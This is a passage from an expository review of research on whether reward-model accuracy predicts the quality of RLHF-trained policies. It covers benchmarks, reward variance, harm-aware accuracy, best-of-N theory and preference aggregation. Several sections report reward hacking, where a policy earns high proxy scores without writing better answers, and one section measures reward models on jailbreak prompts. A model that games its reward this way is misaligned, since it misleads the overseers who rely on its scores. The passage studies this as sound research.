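The gains were small, and going from two answers to five helped about as much as replacing accuracy with a better measure. None of the five-answer measures matched the 0.75 that RewardBench's original pairs had achieved for best-of-N. The extra answers required more labeling. In a simulation that included some labeling errors and held the number of human comparisons fixed, more answers per prompt still helped somewhat for best-of-N but made no significant difference for PPO.

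Calibration error would have been nearly useless for choosing between proxies, at least in this experiment, even though Anthropic's researchers had considered calibration important for reinforcement learning.

### The case for moderate accuracy

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) claim in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that policies do best when the reward model is only moderately accurate. They trained three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, to answer ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models scored the relevance, factuality and completeness of the answers. To vary accuracy, the researchers stopped reward model training after anywhere from two steps to several thousand. They then trained policies with PPO and used three more reward models to judge the results. They report that moderately accurate reward models produced the best policies in all three tasks and for all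 three sizes of T5.

The claim is stronger than the experiment supports. One problem is the judges, which the paper describes as highly accurate:

| Task | Accuracy range of the training reward models | Accuracy of the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 49–69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 64–77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 44–70% | 70.9% |

The judges were less than one percentage point more accurate than the best reward models they were supposed to check. Averaging over many questions removes a judge's random errors but not its systematic ones, so a policy could score well by giving answers the judge wrongly prefers. This makes small differences between policies hard to trust, though there is no obvious reason it would favor moderately accurate reward models.

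Looking for the single best policy also makes a paradox likely. Suppose ten reward models are equally useful and chance decides which one produces the best policy. The most accurate reward model will produce it only one time in ten, and the best policy will usually come from a model of middling accuracy because most of the candidates have middling accuracy. The paper lists one random seed, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs. The trend across nine combinations of task and model size is harder to attribute to chance, but some of that consistency may come from using the same reward models and judges.

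Accuracy here also differs from pairwise preference accuracy because it measures yes-or-no classification. A reward model can score well on such a test by favoring the more common class, which may be how factuality accuracy could start at 64%. For relevance and factuality, the policy received a fixed reward for each class, such as +0.3 or −0.3. The listed settings rescale completeness scores with one fixed mean and standard deviation. If the researchers used those values for every reward model, models with more widely spread scores would have influenced the policy more, whatever their accuracy.

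The last few points of accuracy seem to have made little difference in this setup. Chen and colleagues suggest that very accurate reward models lead to overfitting, and they note that the best reward models gave more variable rewards for relevance and completeness but less variable rewards for factuality. Later work describes the role of reward variance more precisely. The researchers list among their limitations that they used one dataset and one reward model architecture, and they recommend repeating the work with larger language models.

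### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick and colleagues built a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) and checked which of its measures predicted the quality of trained policies, with people as the final judges. They had earlier described this test as prohibitively expensive. One part of PPE contains 16,038 votes by Chatbot Arena users on answers from 20 strong chatbots. The other contains 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems and programming tasks, and 32 sampled answers to each prompt.

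To train the policies, the researchers chose nine popular reward models that did well on RewardBench. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and every reward model scored all of them. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one. For the rejected answer, the researchers drew a rank at random, such as ninth, and used the same rank for every reward model. They then trained one policy with DPO on each of the nine resulting datasets. In September 2024, they put the policies on Chatbot Arena for six days, alongside three unmodified Llama models, and collected 12,190 votes from users who didn't know which model was which.

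| Reward model | Accuracy on human votes | Accuracy on checkable answers | Policy's Arena score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 60% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 61% | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 56% | 1173 |
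| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 61% | 1172 |

The starting model scored 1178, so four of the nine reward models gave no improvement. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. The best policy scored 44 points higher than the worst, so users would prefer it to the worst about 56% of the time.

Accuracy on human votes was the best predictor of the Arena score. It beat several more elaborate measures, and one of these, how well a reward model reproduced the overall ranking of the 20 chatbots, had almost no correlation with the score. Frick and colleagues think accuracy did better because it measures individual choices, while the ranking averages over thousands of them. Accuracy on checkable answers predicted the score less well, and mathematics was the most useful subject. A reward model's results in its weaker categories also predicted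 the score better than its average did. For accuracy, using the weaker categories raised the correlation to as much as 0.80. The researchers suggest that a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak.

The reported correlation for the evaluations overall is 0.77. Based on the table's figures, it is about 0.71 for plain accuracy on human votes and about 0.60 for checkable answers.

### Why RewardBench pointed the other way

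In the same experiment, a reward model's rank on RewardBench was negatively correlated with its policy's rank on Chatbot Arena. RewardBench also measures pairwise accuracy, so the paper's results seem to conflict on whether accuracy predicts how well a trained policy performs.

Both tests used the same formula but different answer pairs. The results differed most clearly for Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, which had led RewardBench but was the least accurate of the nine on human votes. The policy trained with it was no better than the starting model. In most RewardBench pairs, one answer has a clear fault. Arena users chose between answers from two strong chatbots, which might both be right. That is closer to what a reward model has to do when it scores 16 answers from the same policy.

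PPE's human votes also had a built-in advantage, because Arena users supplied the test labels and most of the training prompts, and then judged the trained policies. Accuracy on their votes therefore measures how well a reward model predicts the tastes of the people who will judge the policy. Some of those tastes are superficial. A rule that favored the longer answer agreed with 59.8% of the votes, a higher share than three of the nine reward models achieved. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena scores for length and formatting, the scores' correlations with accuracy on human votes fell slightly, while their correlations with accuracy on the checkable answers stayed the same.

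The choice of models also made RewardBench look worse. The researchers picked nine models that already had high RewardBench scores, so the differences between their scores were small, and some of those differences probably reflected tuning to the benchmark. A negative correlation among nine top models doesn't mean that a reward model scoring 60 would have trained a better policy than one scoring 90.

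DPO may also have made accuracy look better than it would have with PPO. In this setup, the reward model only ranks the answers, so the size of the gaps between scores has no effect. Frick and colleagues warn that PPO might place different demands on reward models and carry a higher risk of overoptimization. That fits the finding by Wen and colleagues that accuracy predicted best-of-N results better than it predicted PPO results.

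### Small samples and narrow ranges

Nine reward models are too few to measure a correlation precisely. The usual method for a confidence interval converts the correlation r to

z = ½ log((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). For r = 0.77 and n = 9, z is 1.02 and the standard error is 0.41. Converting the ends of the 95% interval back gives correlations of about 0.2 and 0.95. So the PPE result is consistent with accuracy being almost a perfect guide or a rather poor one. Even this interval is probably too optimistic, because the researchers compared 12 measures in 12 domains, and the best of many correlations tends to be partly luck.

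Much of the result also depends on two related reward models. The Athene models had the highest accuracy on human votes and produced the best policies. The correlation between accuracy and Arena score is 0.71 across all nine reward models but falls to 0.28 without these two. Some of PPE's developers had built the Athene models, but the votes were blind, so that is no reason to exclude them.

The drop also illustrates a more general problem. A correlation depends on how widely the reward models' accuracies vary, as well as on how much accuracy matters. Suppose the correlation is 0.75 across a wide range of reward models. Accuracy then accounts for 0.75², or 56%, of the variance in policy quality, and other things account for 44%. Now take a group whose accuracies are spread only 30% as widely. If each point of accuracy is worth as much as before, the variance due to accuracy shrinks to 0.3²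 × 56%, or about 5% of the original total, while the other 44% stays the same. The new correlation is

√(0.051 / (0.051 + 0.4375)) = 0.32

The same calculation for other ranges, starting from the two Pearson correlations that Wen and colleagues found, gives:

| Spread of accuracies | Starting from 0.75 (best-of-N) | Starting from 0.64 (PPO) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Half | 0.49 | 0.38 |
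| 30% | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.08 |

Developers mostly compare the top few models on a leaderboard, which tends to produce narrow groups like those in the lower rows. A study of such a group could easily find no correlation, or a negative one if the sample is small, even if accuracy matters just as much as it did for the models with flipped labels.

Correlations of 0.75 and 0.61 would count as fairly strong in most fields, but accuracy is still a weak guide for choosing between reward models that are already close. If the correlation is 0.75 and the scatter is roughly normal, a reward model that is two standard deviations more accurate than another will train the better policy about 95% of the time. If it is only 0.3 standard deviations more accurate, it will do so about 60% of the time. At the lower correlation for PPO, a model that is one standard deviation more accurate still has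 a 28% chance of training the worse policy, so reversed rankings like the one at Google should be fairly common.

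## Why equally accurate reward models train unequal policies, 2024 to 2026

Two reward models with the same accuracy often train policies of different quality, which would not happen if random error were their only fault. Since 2025, researchers at Princeton have worked out two ways this can happen under policy gradient methods. A reward model can rank answers correctly but score them so nearly alike that the policy barely learns. A ranking mistake can also do great harm, no harm or even some good, depending on which answers it involves. Accuracy is a better measure for best-of-N, which uses only the order of the scores.

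### When random error is the only fault

Wen and colleagues worked out what accuracy would mean in the case that Gao and colleagues had considered, where the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise and both are normally distributed. Let ρ be the correlation between the proxy and gold rewards across the policy's answers. Then

ρ² = variance of gold reward / (variance of gold reward + variance of noise)

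They wrote accuracy as an integral and solved it numerically. It also has a closed form, which their paper doesn't give but which follows from some geometry. Take two random answers. Let G be the gap between their gold rewards and D the gap between their proxy rewards, each rescaled to a variance of 1. The gaps have the same correlation as the rewards, so

D = ρG + √(1 − ρ²) × E

where E is noise independent of G. Now plot G and E as the coordinates of a point. The point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, and G and D have opposite signs only if it lies in one of two wedges, each with an angle of arccos ρ. The wedges cover arccos(ρ)/π of the circle, so

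pairwise accuracy = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

The same assumptions determine how much gold reward a developer gains by optimizing the proxy. A share ρ² of the apparent gain is real, which was 75% in the example from Gao and colleagues. Best-of-N with the proxy achieves a share ρ of the gain from best-of-N with the gold reward itself, because noise spreads the proxy's scores more widely by a factor of 1/ρ.

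| Pairwise accuracy | Share of the proxy's gain that is real (ρ²) | Gain compared with selecting by gold reward (ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 31% |
| 70% | 35% | 59% |
| 75% | 50% | 71% |
| 80% | 65% | 81% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |

If reward models worked like this, two proxies with the same accuracy would yield the same gold reward at every N, and raising accuracy from 70% to 80% would increase the gain by more than a third.

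Wen and colleagues' data don't fit this well. When they plotted accuracy against the actual share of the gain under best-of-N, some proxies did not fall on the predicted curve. They suggest that errors other than independent noise were involved, which would also explain why the gold reward fell under heavy selection in some of their experiments.

The calculation also assumes that optimization picks among answers the policy already writes, by score alone. Best-of-N does this, but a policy gradient method changes the policy itself, by an amount that depends on the gaps between scores.

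### Reward variance

Razin and colleagues studied this dependence through reward variance, which measures how widely a reward model spreads its scores over a policy's answers to a prompt:

reward variance = average of (r(x, y) − average score)² = ½ × average of (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

Here y and y′ are two answers drawn independently from the policy. The two equally accurate reward models in the opening example have score gaps of 1 and 0.01. If the policy produces both answers equally often, the variances are 0.25 and 0.000025.

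The simplest policy to analyze has one adjustable number, called a logit, for each possible answer. Raising a logit makes that answer more probable. The gradient for an answer's logit is the answer's probability π(y) times its advantage A(y). Squaring these and adding them up gives

sum of π(y)² × A(y)² ≤ sum of π(y) × A(y)² = reward variance

because no probability is greater than 1. The length of the gradient therefore can't exceed the standard deviation of the scores. If the scores are nearly equal, the objective is nearly flat around the starting policy, and no small change to the policy makes much difference to its average score.

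A small gradient at the start might still grow quickly. Razin and colleagues ruled this out by proving that when the variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are small too. The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least

constant × (reward variance)^(−1/3)

so dividing the variance by 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long. The result covers the gold reward as well as the proxy, with or without a KL penalty, and applies to any language model that writes one token at a time. The constant depends on how strongly the network's outputs respond to its weights. In theory that response could grow during training and make up for low variance, but it didn't seem to in their experiments.

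They also proved that a reward model's accuracy can have almost no effect on how quickly training raises the gold reward. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes training arbitrarily slow, because it gives nearly equal scores to all the answers the policy is likely to write. There is also a reward model that scores one good answer far above the rest and puts every other pair in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible answers, its accuracy is at most 0.2%, but training with it raises the gold reward quickly as long as the policy already writes the good answer now and then.

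This comparison assumes a separate logit for every answer, exact gradients and extremely small training steps. Razin and colleagues prove that at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models lead to fast training and others to slow training, but the proof doesn't show how common either kind is among the reward models developers use.

### Training with a perfectly accurate reward model

To see whether this matters for real language models, Razin and colleagues used Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, as the starting policy and the reward model ArmoRM as the gold reward. They trained five proxy reward models on preference pairs labelled by ArmoRM. The proxies differed only in the share of prompts whose pairs contained the policy's own answers rather than the original answers from UltraFeedback.

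They then made a sixth reward model by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 for half of the training prompts. This leaves every ranking intact but almost removes the differences in score between answers to those prompts.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% policy answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
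| Trained on 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Trained on 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Trained on 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward, shrunk for half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Before measuring variance, the researchers rescaled each reward model so that its scores over all prompts and answers had a variance of 1. Each variance in the table is therefore roughly the share of total variance that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt. For the gold reward, that share is about a quarter. The rest comes from differences in average score between prompts, which the policy can't learn from because it doesn't choose its prompts.

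The gold reward rose much more slowly when the policy was trained on the shrunken gold reward than when it was trained on less accurate proxies. For the first couple of epochs, one proxy even worked better than the unaltered gold reward. With longer training, the proxies' lower accuracy made the gold reward level off sooner, and it could start to fall. Policies trained on the accurate reward models also reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence from the starting policy.

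The shrunken reward is an artificial case, and its effect may depend on the algorithm. These runs used RLOO, with one scaling factor for all prompts. Standard GRPO divides the scores for each prompt by their standard deviation, which would cancel the shrinking. The researchers used GRPO with public reward models, but not in this experiment. Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't help, because it magnifies the sampling noise in the gradient along with the signal. It didn't change the results in preliminary tests.

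After one epoch, the increase in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. But each correlation comes from six reward models, and the negative ones depend heavily on the inclusion of a perfectly accurate reward model designed to train policies slowly. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship with accuracy depends on the reward models compared.

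Reward variance was also a less reliable predictor in their replications. With a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy, its correlation with the increase in gold reward was 0.41, although the combined measure still reached 0.89. In another replication, they first trained the policy on the same dataset as the reward models. The five proxies had similar variances, between 0.69 and 0.76, and the correlations dropped to 0.26 for variance and 0.29 for the combined measure. Variance, like accuracy, is a poor predictor when it differs little between proxies.

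### On-policy accuracy and the choice of policy

The five trained proxies also show how much accuracy depends on whose answers are in the test. The proxy trained only on UltraFeedback answers had the highest off-policy accuracy, 76.2%, and the lowest on-policy accuracy, 58.7%. The proxy trained only on the policy's answers had the lowest off-policy accuracy and the highest on-policy accuracy. A developer who picked a proxy by its accuracy on UltraFeedback would have chosen the one that judged the policy's own answers least accurately.

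Razin and colleagues found that proxies with high off-policy but low on-policy accuracy trained poor policies and tended to cause reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores without writing better answers. This result may support testing reward models on the policy's own answers, but on-policy accuracy and reward variance rise together across the five proxies, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

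Unlike the Princeton study, Wen and colleagues had earlier found that test pairs from the policy itself were not consistently better predictors. The two results may be compatible, because Wen's reward models differed in how many training labels were wrong, which probably affects accuracy on answers from any source, while the Princeton proxies differed in the source of the answers they were trained on.

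Reward variance also depends on the policy, so the best reward model for one policy may be a bad choice for another. Suppose a prompt has two excellent answers. One reward model gives a high score only to the first, and another only to the second. A policy that often writes the first answer and almost never the second will learn quickly from the first reward model but almost nothing from the second, which gives the same low score to nearly everything the policy writes. Razin and colleagues proved a version of this, again for policies with one logit per answer.

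They then trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The reward model that produced the largest increase in gold reward varied from policy to policy, and it wasn't always the most accurate one. RM-Gemma-2B, which had the lowest RewardBench score, had the highest reward variance for every policy. As expected, it produced the largest increases in proxy reward, but because it was inaccurate, it didn't produce the largest increases in gold reward.

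### Spread between equally good answers

A developer who selected only for high reward variance could end up with a reward model that exaggerates differences that don't matter. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that variance helps only when it separates better answers from worse ones. Their example is the request "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several correct answers because there were singles and doubles titles. Skywork's first reward model gave Novak Djokovic, the men's singles champion, −1.3 and Robert Farah, a men's doubles champion, −19.3. It gave Jack Sock, who won neither title, −18.8, slightly more than Farah.

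A policy trained on these scores would learn to prefer Djokovic to Farah because his score is 18 points higher, although both answers are right. The gap adds a lot to reward variance without helping the user. Viswanathan and colleagues propose measuring separately how often a reward model ranks a better answer above a worse one and how often it gives equally good answers roughly equal scores. On this prompt, if gaps of up to 3 points count as ties, Skywork's model gets 83% on the first measure and 25% on the second.

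They also grouped similar scores together before training, so that small differences no longer counted. On tests of mathematics and instruction following, the resulting policies were never significantly worse than policies trained on the raw scores, and were often much better. This fits their explanation and doesn't contradict the proof that some variance is necessary. A policy can't learn from a reward model that gives every answer the same score, even though such a model has no spread between equally good answers.

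### Errors that slow training and errors that speed it up

In April 2026, Shang and colleagues, whose group overlaps with the earlier Princeton team, asked which ranking errors hurt a policy. They started from the fact that a policy gradient pushes each answer's logit in proportion to the answer's probability times its advantage. A common answer that is slightly above average can therefore get a bigger push than a rare, excellent one.

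In one of their examples, there are five possible answers. The best has a gold reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and three bad ones have −1. The policy starts out writing the mediocre answer half the time and the best answer 5% of the time. The table compares training on the gold reward with training on a proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1:

| Answer | Starting probability | Gold reward | Push on logit | Proxy reward | Push on logit |
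|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5% | 1 | +0.05 | 1 | +0.095 |
| Mediocre | 50% | 0.8 | +0.40 | −1 | −0.05 |
| Each bad answer | 15% | −1 | −0.15 | −1 | −0.015 |

With the gold reward, training pushes up the mediocre answer's probability eight times as hard as the best answer's. The mediocre answer's probability rises so fast that the best answer's falls at first. The policy ends up writing the mediocre answer almost every time, then stalls because little reward variance is left. With the proxy, probability moves straight to the best answer. The proxy correctly ranks only four of the seven pairs in which one answer is truly better, an accuracy of 57%, but the policy still reaches the best answer sooner with it than with the gold reward.

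Shang and colleagues proved that this delay can be arbitrarily long. If p is the best answer's starting probability, the time needed grows at least as fast as (1/p)^(14/13) with the gold reward and no faster than 1/p with the proxy. They sort errors by their effect on the policy:

- A harmful error scores a bad answer above the best one, which invites reward hacking. Giving a common bad answer a middling score can also be harmful, because the policy may stall on it.
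- A benign error has almost no effect. Examples are a wrong score for an answer the policy hardly ever writes, and a wrong score that is below the policy's average, as long as the answer isn't the best one.
- A beneficial error gives a low score to a mediocre answer that the policy writes more often than the best one.

The theory covers a single prompt, exact gradients and a simple policy whose logits are weighted sums of fixed features. The proof about mediocre answers also assumes that the answers share no features, so training on one doesn't directly raise the logit of another. If the mediocre and best answers are similar, learning to give one can help the policy learn to give the other, so it need not stall. A mediocre essay and a good one have a lot in common, so the effect may well be weaker in real language models than in the example.

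There is some evidence from training that a reward that distinguishes less between answers can produce a better policy. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half credit for each instruction. The other gave credit only for satisfying both, so it scored a half-right answer the same as a completely wrong one. When one instruction was much easier for the policy at the start, half credit could lead it to learn only that one. All-or-nothing credit led it to learn both in about half of the runs, but neither in the others.

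### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues used the theory to adjust pairwise accuracy. Write V for the average score that the reward model gives to the policy's own answers to a prompt, which they estimated from ten samples. Then

harm-aware accuracy = share of pairs with r(rejected) < max(r(preferred), V)

Ordinary accuracy leaves out V, the policy's average score. Suppose the preferred answer scores 1.0, the rejected answer scores 1.5, and V is 2.0. The ranking is wrong, but harm-aware accuracy doesn't count the error because training would push the policy away from both answers. If the rejected answer scored 2.5, both measures would count the error. When a test item has several rejected answers, the highest-scoring rejected answer has to pass.

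They compared the two measures using 13 public reward models and four small policies. They trained each combination three times with RLOO on UltraFeedback prompts, again with ArmoRM as the gold reward, and measured accuracy on the same kind of prompts. The following rank correlations between accuracy and the increase in gold reward are calculated from their published results and rounded:

| Policy | Ordinary accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy |
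|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.1 | just under 0.4 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Harm-aware accuracy does better for the two Llama policies and makes little difference for the others. The two measures are almost identical for Qwen because it starts out so weak that few rejected answers score below its average. No correlation reaches 0.4. With 13 reward models, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.3, so even the improvement for the smaller Llama policy is uncertain.

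For the Llama policies, choosing the reward model with the highest ordinary accuracy gave 74% and 82% of the increase available from the best of the 13 reward models. Choosing by harm-aware accuracy led to the best model. For OLMo, choosing by harm-aware accuracy led to a slightly worse reward model than choosing by ordinary accuracy. Giving more weight to pairs of answers that the policy was likely to write didn't consistently help.

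Low correlations like these don't always mean that a developer who picked a reward model by accuracy would have chosen badly. The 13 accuracies lie in a narrow range, from 78% to 86%, and many of the policies ended up about equally good. For Qwen, ten of the 13 reward models raised the gold reward by between 2.18 and 2.26, so there was very little difference among them for accuracy to predict.

One result is much harder to excuse. InternLM2's 1.8-billion-parameter reward model and one of Skywork's, built on Qwen3-1.7B, have practically the same accuracy on these prompts, 82.8% and 82.6%. They changed the policies' gold rewards as follows:

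| Policy | InternLM2 reward model | Skywork reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | +0.22 | +0.27 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −1.95 | +0.39 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | +0.28 | +0.24 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | −0.97 | +2.20 |

Of the 13 reward models, InternLM2's was the best for OLMo but made two of the other policies much worse. After the smaller Llama policy was trained with InternLM2's reward model, a GPT judge preferred its answers to those of the untrained version only 0.9% of the time, compared with 70.4% after training with Skywork's. Harm-aware accuracy did not predict this difference, since with this policy it was 85.0% for InternLM2's reward model and 85.2% for Skywork's.

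InternLM2's reward model is among the lowest scorers on RewardBench 2, which would have been a warning. But RM-Gemma-2B scores even lower, and it was the second-best reward model for the larger Llama policy. Overall, accuracy on RewardBench 2 pairs predicted the results worse than accuracy on the training prompts did, and by the same calculation its correlation with the results is negative for three of the four policies. Shang and colleagues think all such measures are limited because a ranking contains only coarse information about the gold reward and because benchmarks often lack the prompts and answers that matter in training.

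### The case for accuracy in best-of-N

These problems with score gaps don't apply to best-of-N. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it, because the model ranks any N answers in the same order as the gold reward and so selects the same one. The shrunken gold reward that slowed policy gradient training would work as well as the original.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, analyze how much a reward model's mistakes can worsen the answers it selects. They measure a reward model by its pairwise win-rate error ε, the probability that it disagrees with the true reward about how two answers drawn from the policy compare, counting a disagreement about a tie as half. If there are no ties, ε is one minus on-policy pairwise accuracy. They measure the result by win rate, which is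 how often the selected answer beats a random answer from the original policy.

Their main theorem compares best-of-N with any better policy one might hope to match. Suppose that policy never makes an answer more than M times as probable as the original policy does. Then best-of-N with N of about M × log(1/ε) has a win rate that falls short by at most

constant × N × ε × log(1/ε)

The bound grows with N because best-of-N can make any answer up to N times as probable as before. If the mistakes are concentrated among high-scoring answers, they can become up to N times as common in the output. Sriraman and Block also proved that, with a well-chosen N, no other way of selecting from sampled answers and their scores can beat best-of-N by more than a logarithmic factor in the worst case.

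The theorem supports measuring reward models by pairwise comparisons when the developer plans to use best-of-N, but it doesn't show that today's reward models are accurate enough. Ignoring the constant, the bound is about 5.5 for N = 16 and an accuracy of 75%, which is uninformative because a win rate can't fall short by more than 1. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would take an accuracy of about 99.9%. Real mistakes are presumably distributed less harmfully than in the worst case, but accuracy alone doesn't show how they are distributed. The theorem also requires accuracy on the policy's own answers, which a public benchmark doesn't measure.

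The choice to measure results by win rate also matters. An earlier analysis by Audrey Huang, Block and others measured reward models by squared error and results by average reward, and found best-of-N suboptimal. Sriraman and Block reply that nobody observes the true reward as a number, so win rate is often the more meaningful goal. That seems right for many chatbot answers. But win rate counts every loss equally, so recommending a lethal dose lowers a chatbot's score no more than writing a slightly clumsy sentence. Sriraman and Block confirm that a small pairwise error doesn't guarantee a small loss of average reward.

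To stop the output from getting worse as N grows, they also propose picking at random from the top 1/M of the sampled answers instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. In the earlier example with one lethal answer in 10,000, choosing from the top 1% would keep the lethal answer to about 1% of outputs however many answers the policy wrote, compared with 63% for ordinary best-of-10,000. The average gold reward would be about 0.89 instead of −5.95.

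## Disagreement, cycles and ties among preferences, 2023 to 2026

Pairwise accuracy scores a reward model as right or wrong on every test pair, so it requires one answer in each pair to be better. That requirement may not hold when people want different things, when their combined choices form a cycle (A over B, B over C, and C over A), or when two answers are equally good. Careless labeling is a different problem, because a better answer still exists even if the labeler missed it.

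### Premises from economics and psychology

*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the ideas behind RLHF back to 1662, when *The Port-Royal Logic* advised people to consider both how good or bad an outcome is and how likely it is. Jeremy Bentham later argued that everything in life could be weighed. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that someone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximizing the average of a numerical utility. Reinforcement learning then added the premise that more reward means better behavior.

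These premises were more reasonable in their original settings. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem concerns one person, and a game or control problem usually has a fixed reward. RLHF pools the choices of many people, whose preferences also change with time and context. Developers therefore rely on further premises that they rarely state, such as that pairwise choices are an adequate basis for human values and that one model can represent many users by combining their preferences. Economists disagree about whether preferences can be combined this way, and Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem implies that no method of combining them can meet every reasonable standard of fairness.

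Lambert and colleagues also criticize the usual test on held-out pairs, which they call "unlikely to illuminate any conflicts in the data" that come from pooling people or contexts. Their paper is a historical argument with no experiments, but other researchers soon worked out how pooling affects a reward model's scores.

### Pooling people with different aims

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's choice but that the reward model doesn't receive as input, such as the person's income, their mood or the instructions they were following.

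Their example is a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Its developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose that 80% of users have high incomes and find the information a slight nuisance, worth −1 to each of them, while it is worth +20 to each of the other 20%. On average, mentioning the grant is worth

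0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = +3.2

But 80% of the votes go to the answer that leaves out the grant. The Bradley-Terry loss trains the reward model to score that answer log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, higher, and training on those scores teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out. Pairwise accuracy can't reveal the problem, because a reward model that scores the answer without the grant higher gets 80% on these votes, while one that scores the answer with it higher gets 20%.

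Fitting the same votes differently would not solve this. If the information were worth −20 to the majority and +1 to the minority, the votes would be identical, but leaving it out would be right. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons with hidden context are not, in general, enough to determine which answer has the higher average value. They also warn that giving more weight to strong feelings could let the people with the most extreme preferences decide.

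With more than two answers, the fitted scores follow a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to another answer:

Borda count of a = average over answers b of P(a preferred to b)

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Bradley-Terry loss ranks answers in this order if the data is unlimited, every pair is equally likely to appear, and the model can give each answer any score. The order also matches a ranking by average value when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. The Pell Grant example does not meet that condition because income matters much more for one answer than for the other.

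The Borda order can contradict the majority. Suppose that 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. These are the actual preferences and the probabilities that a fitted Bradley-Terry model would predict:

| Pair | People who prefer the first | Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

A beats both rivals, but B has the higher Borda count, 0.7 to 0.6 (leaving out comparisons of an answer with itself), because everyone prefers it to C. The training loss therefore gives B the highest score, and best-of-N would pick it. Pairwise accuracy is higher when A is ranked first, at 73% of votes, than for the order that the loss produces, at 67%. So the training loss and the accuracy test can favor different reward models, even with unlimited data. B may still be the better choice if the 40%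 who prefer it to A strongly dislike A. But B scores higher than A only because C is among the answers.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that every method of learning from preferences is implicitly a rule for collective decisions. It also notes that the comparison with voting is limited, because an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can write a vast number of related answers and changes as developers collect more data.

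### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one score

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect on Anthropic's public comparisons. In about half of these, labelers chose the more helpful reply, and in the rest they chose the more harmless one. A reward model trained on both halves doesn't know which instruction applied. The researchers checked how often each reward model preferred a harmful reply to a safe one on prompts designed to trick chatbots, known as jailbreaks:

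| Training data and method | Preferred the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, standard | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, standard | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, distribution of scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, distribution, cautious scoring | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows use the same reward model, which gives each reply a range of possible scores with a probability for each. A reply that is helpful but dangerous gets a wide range, because some labelers would have chosen it and others rejected it. Cautious scoring uses a low value from that range, the 1st percentile. This cut the failure rate by more than half but left helpfulness accuracy unchanged, so the improvement in safety could not be seen from helpfulness accuracy alone. The researchers didn't train policies on these scores, so the effect on a finished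 chatbot is unknown.

### How often annotators disagree

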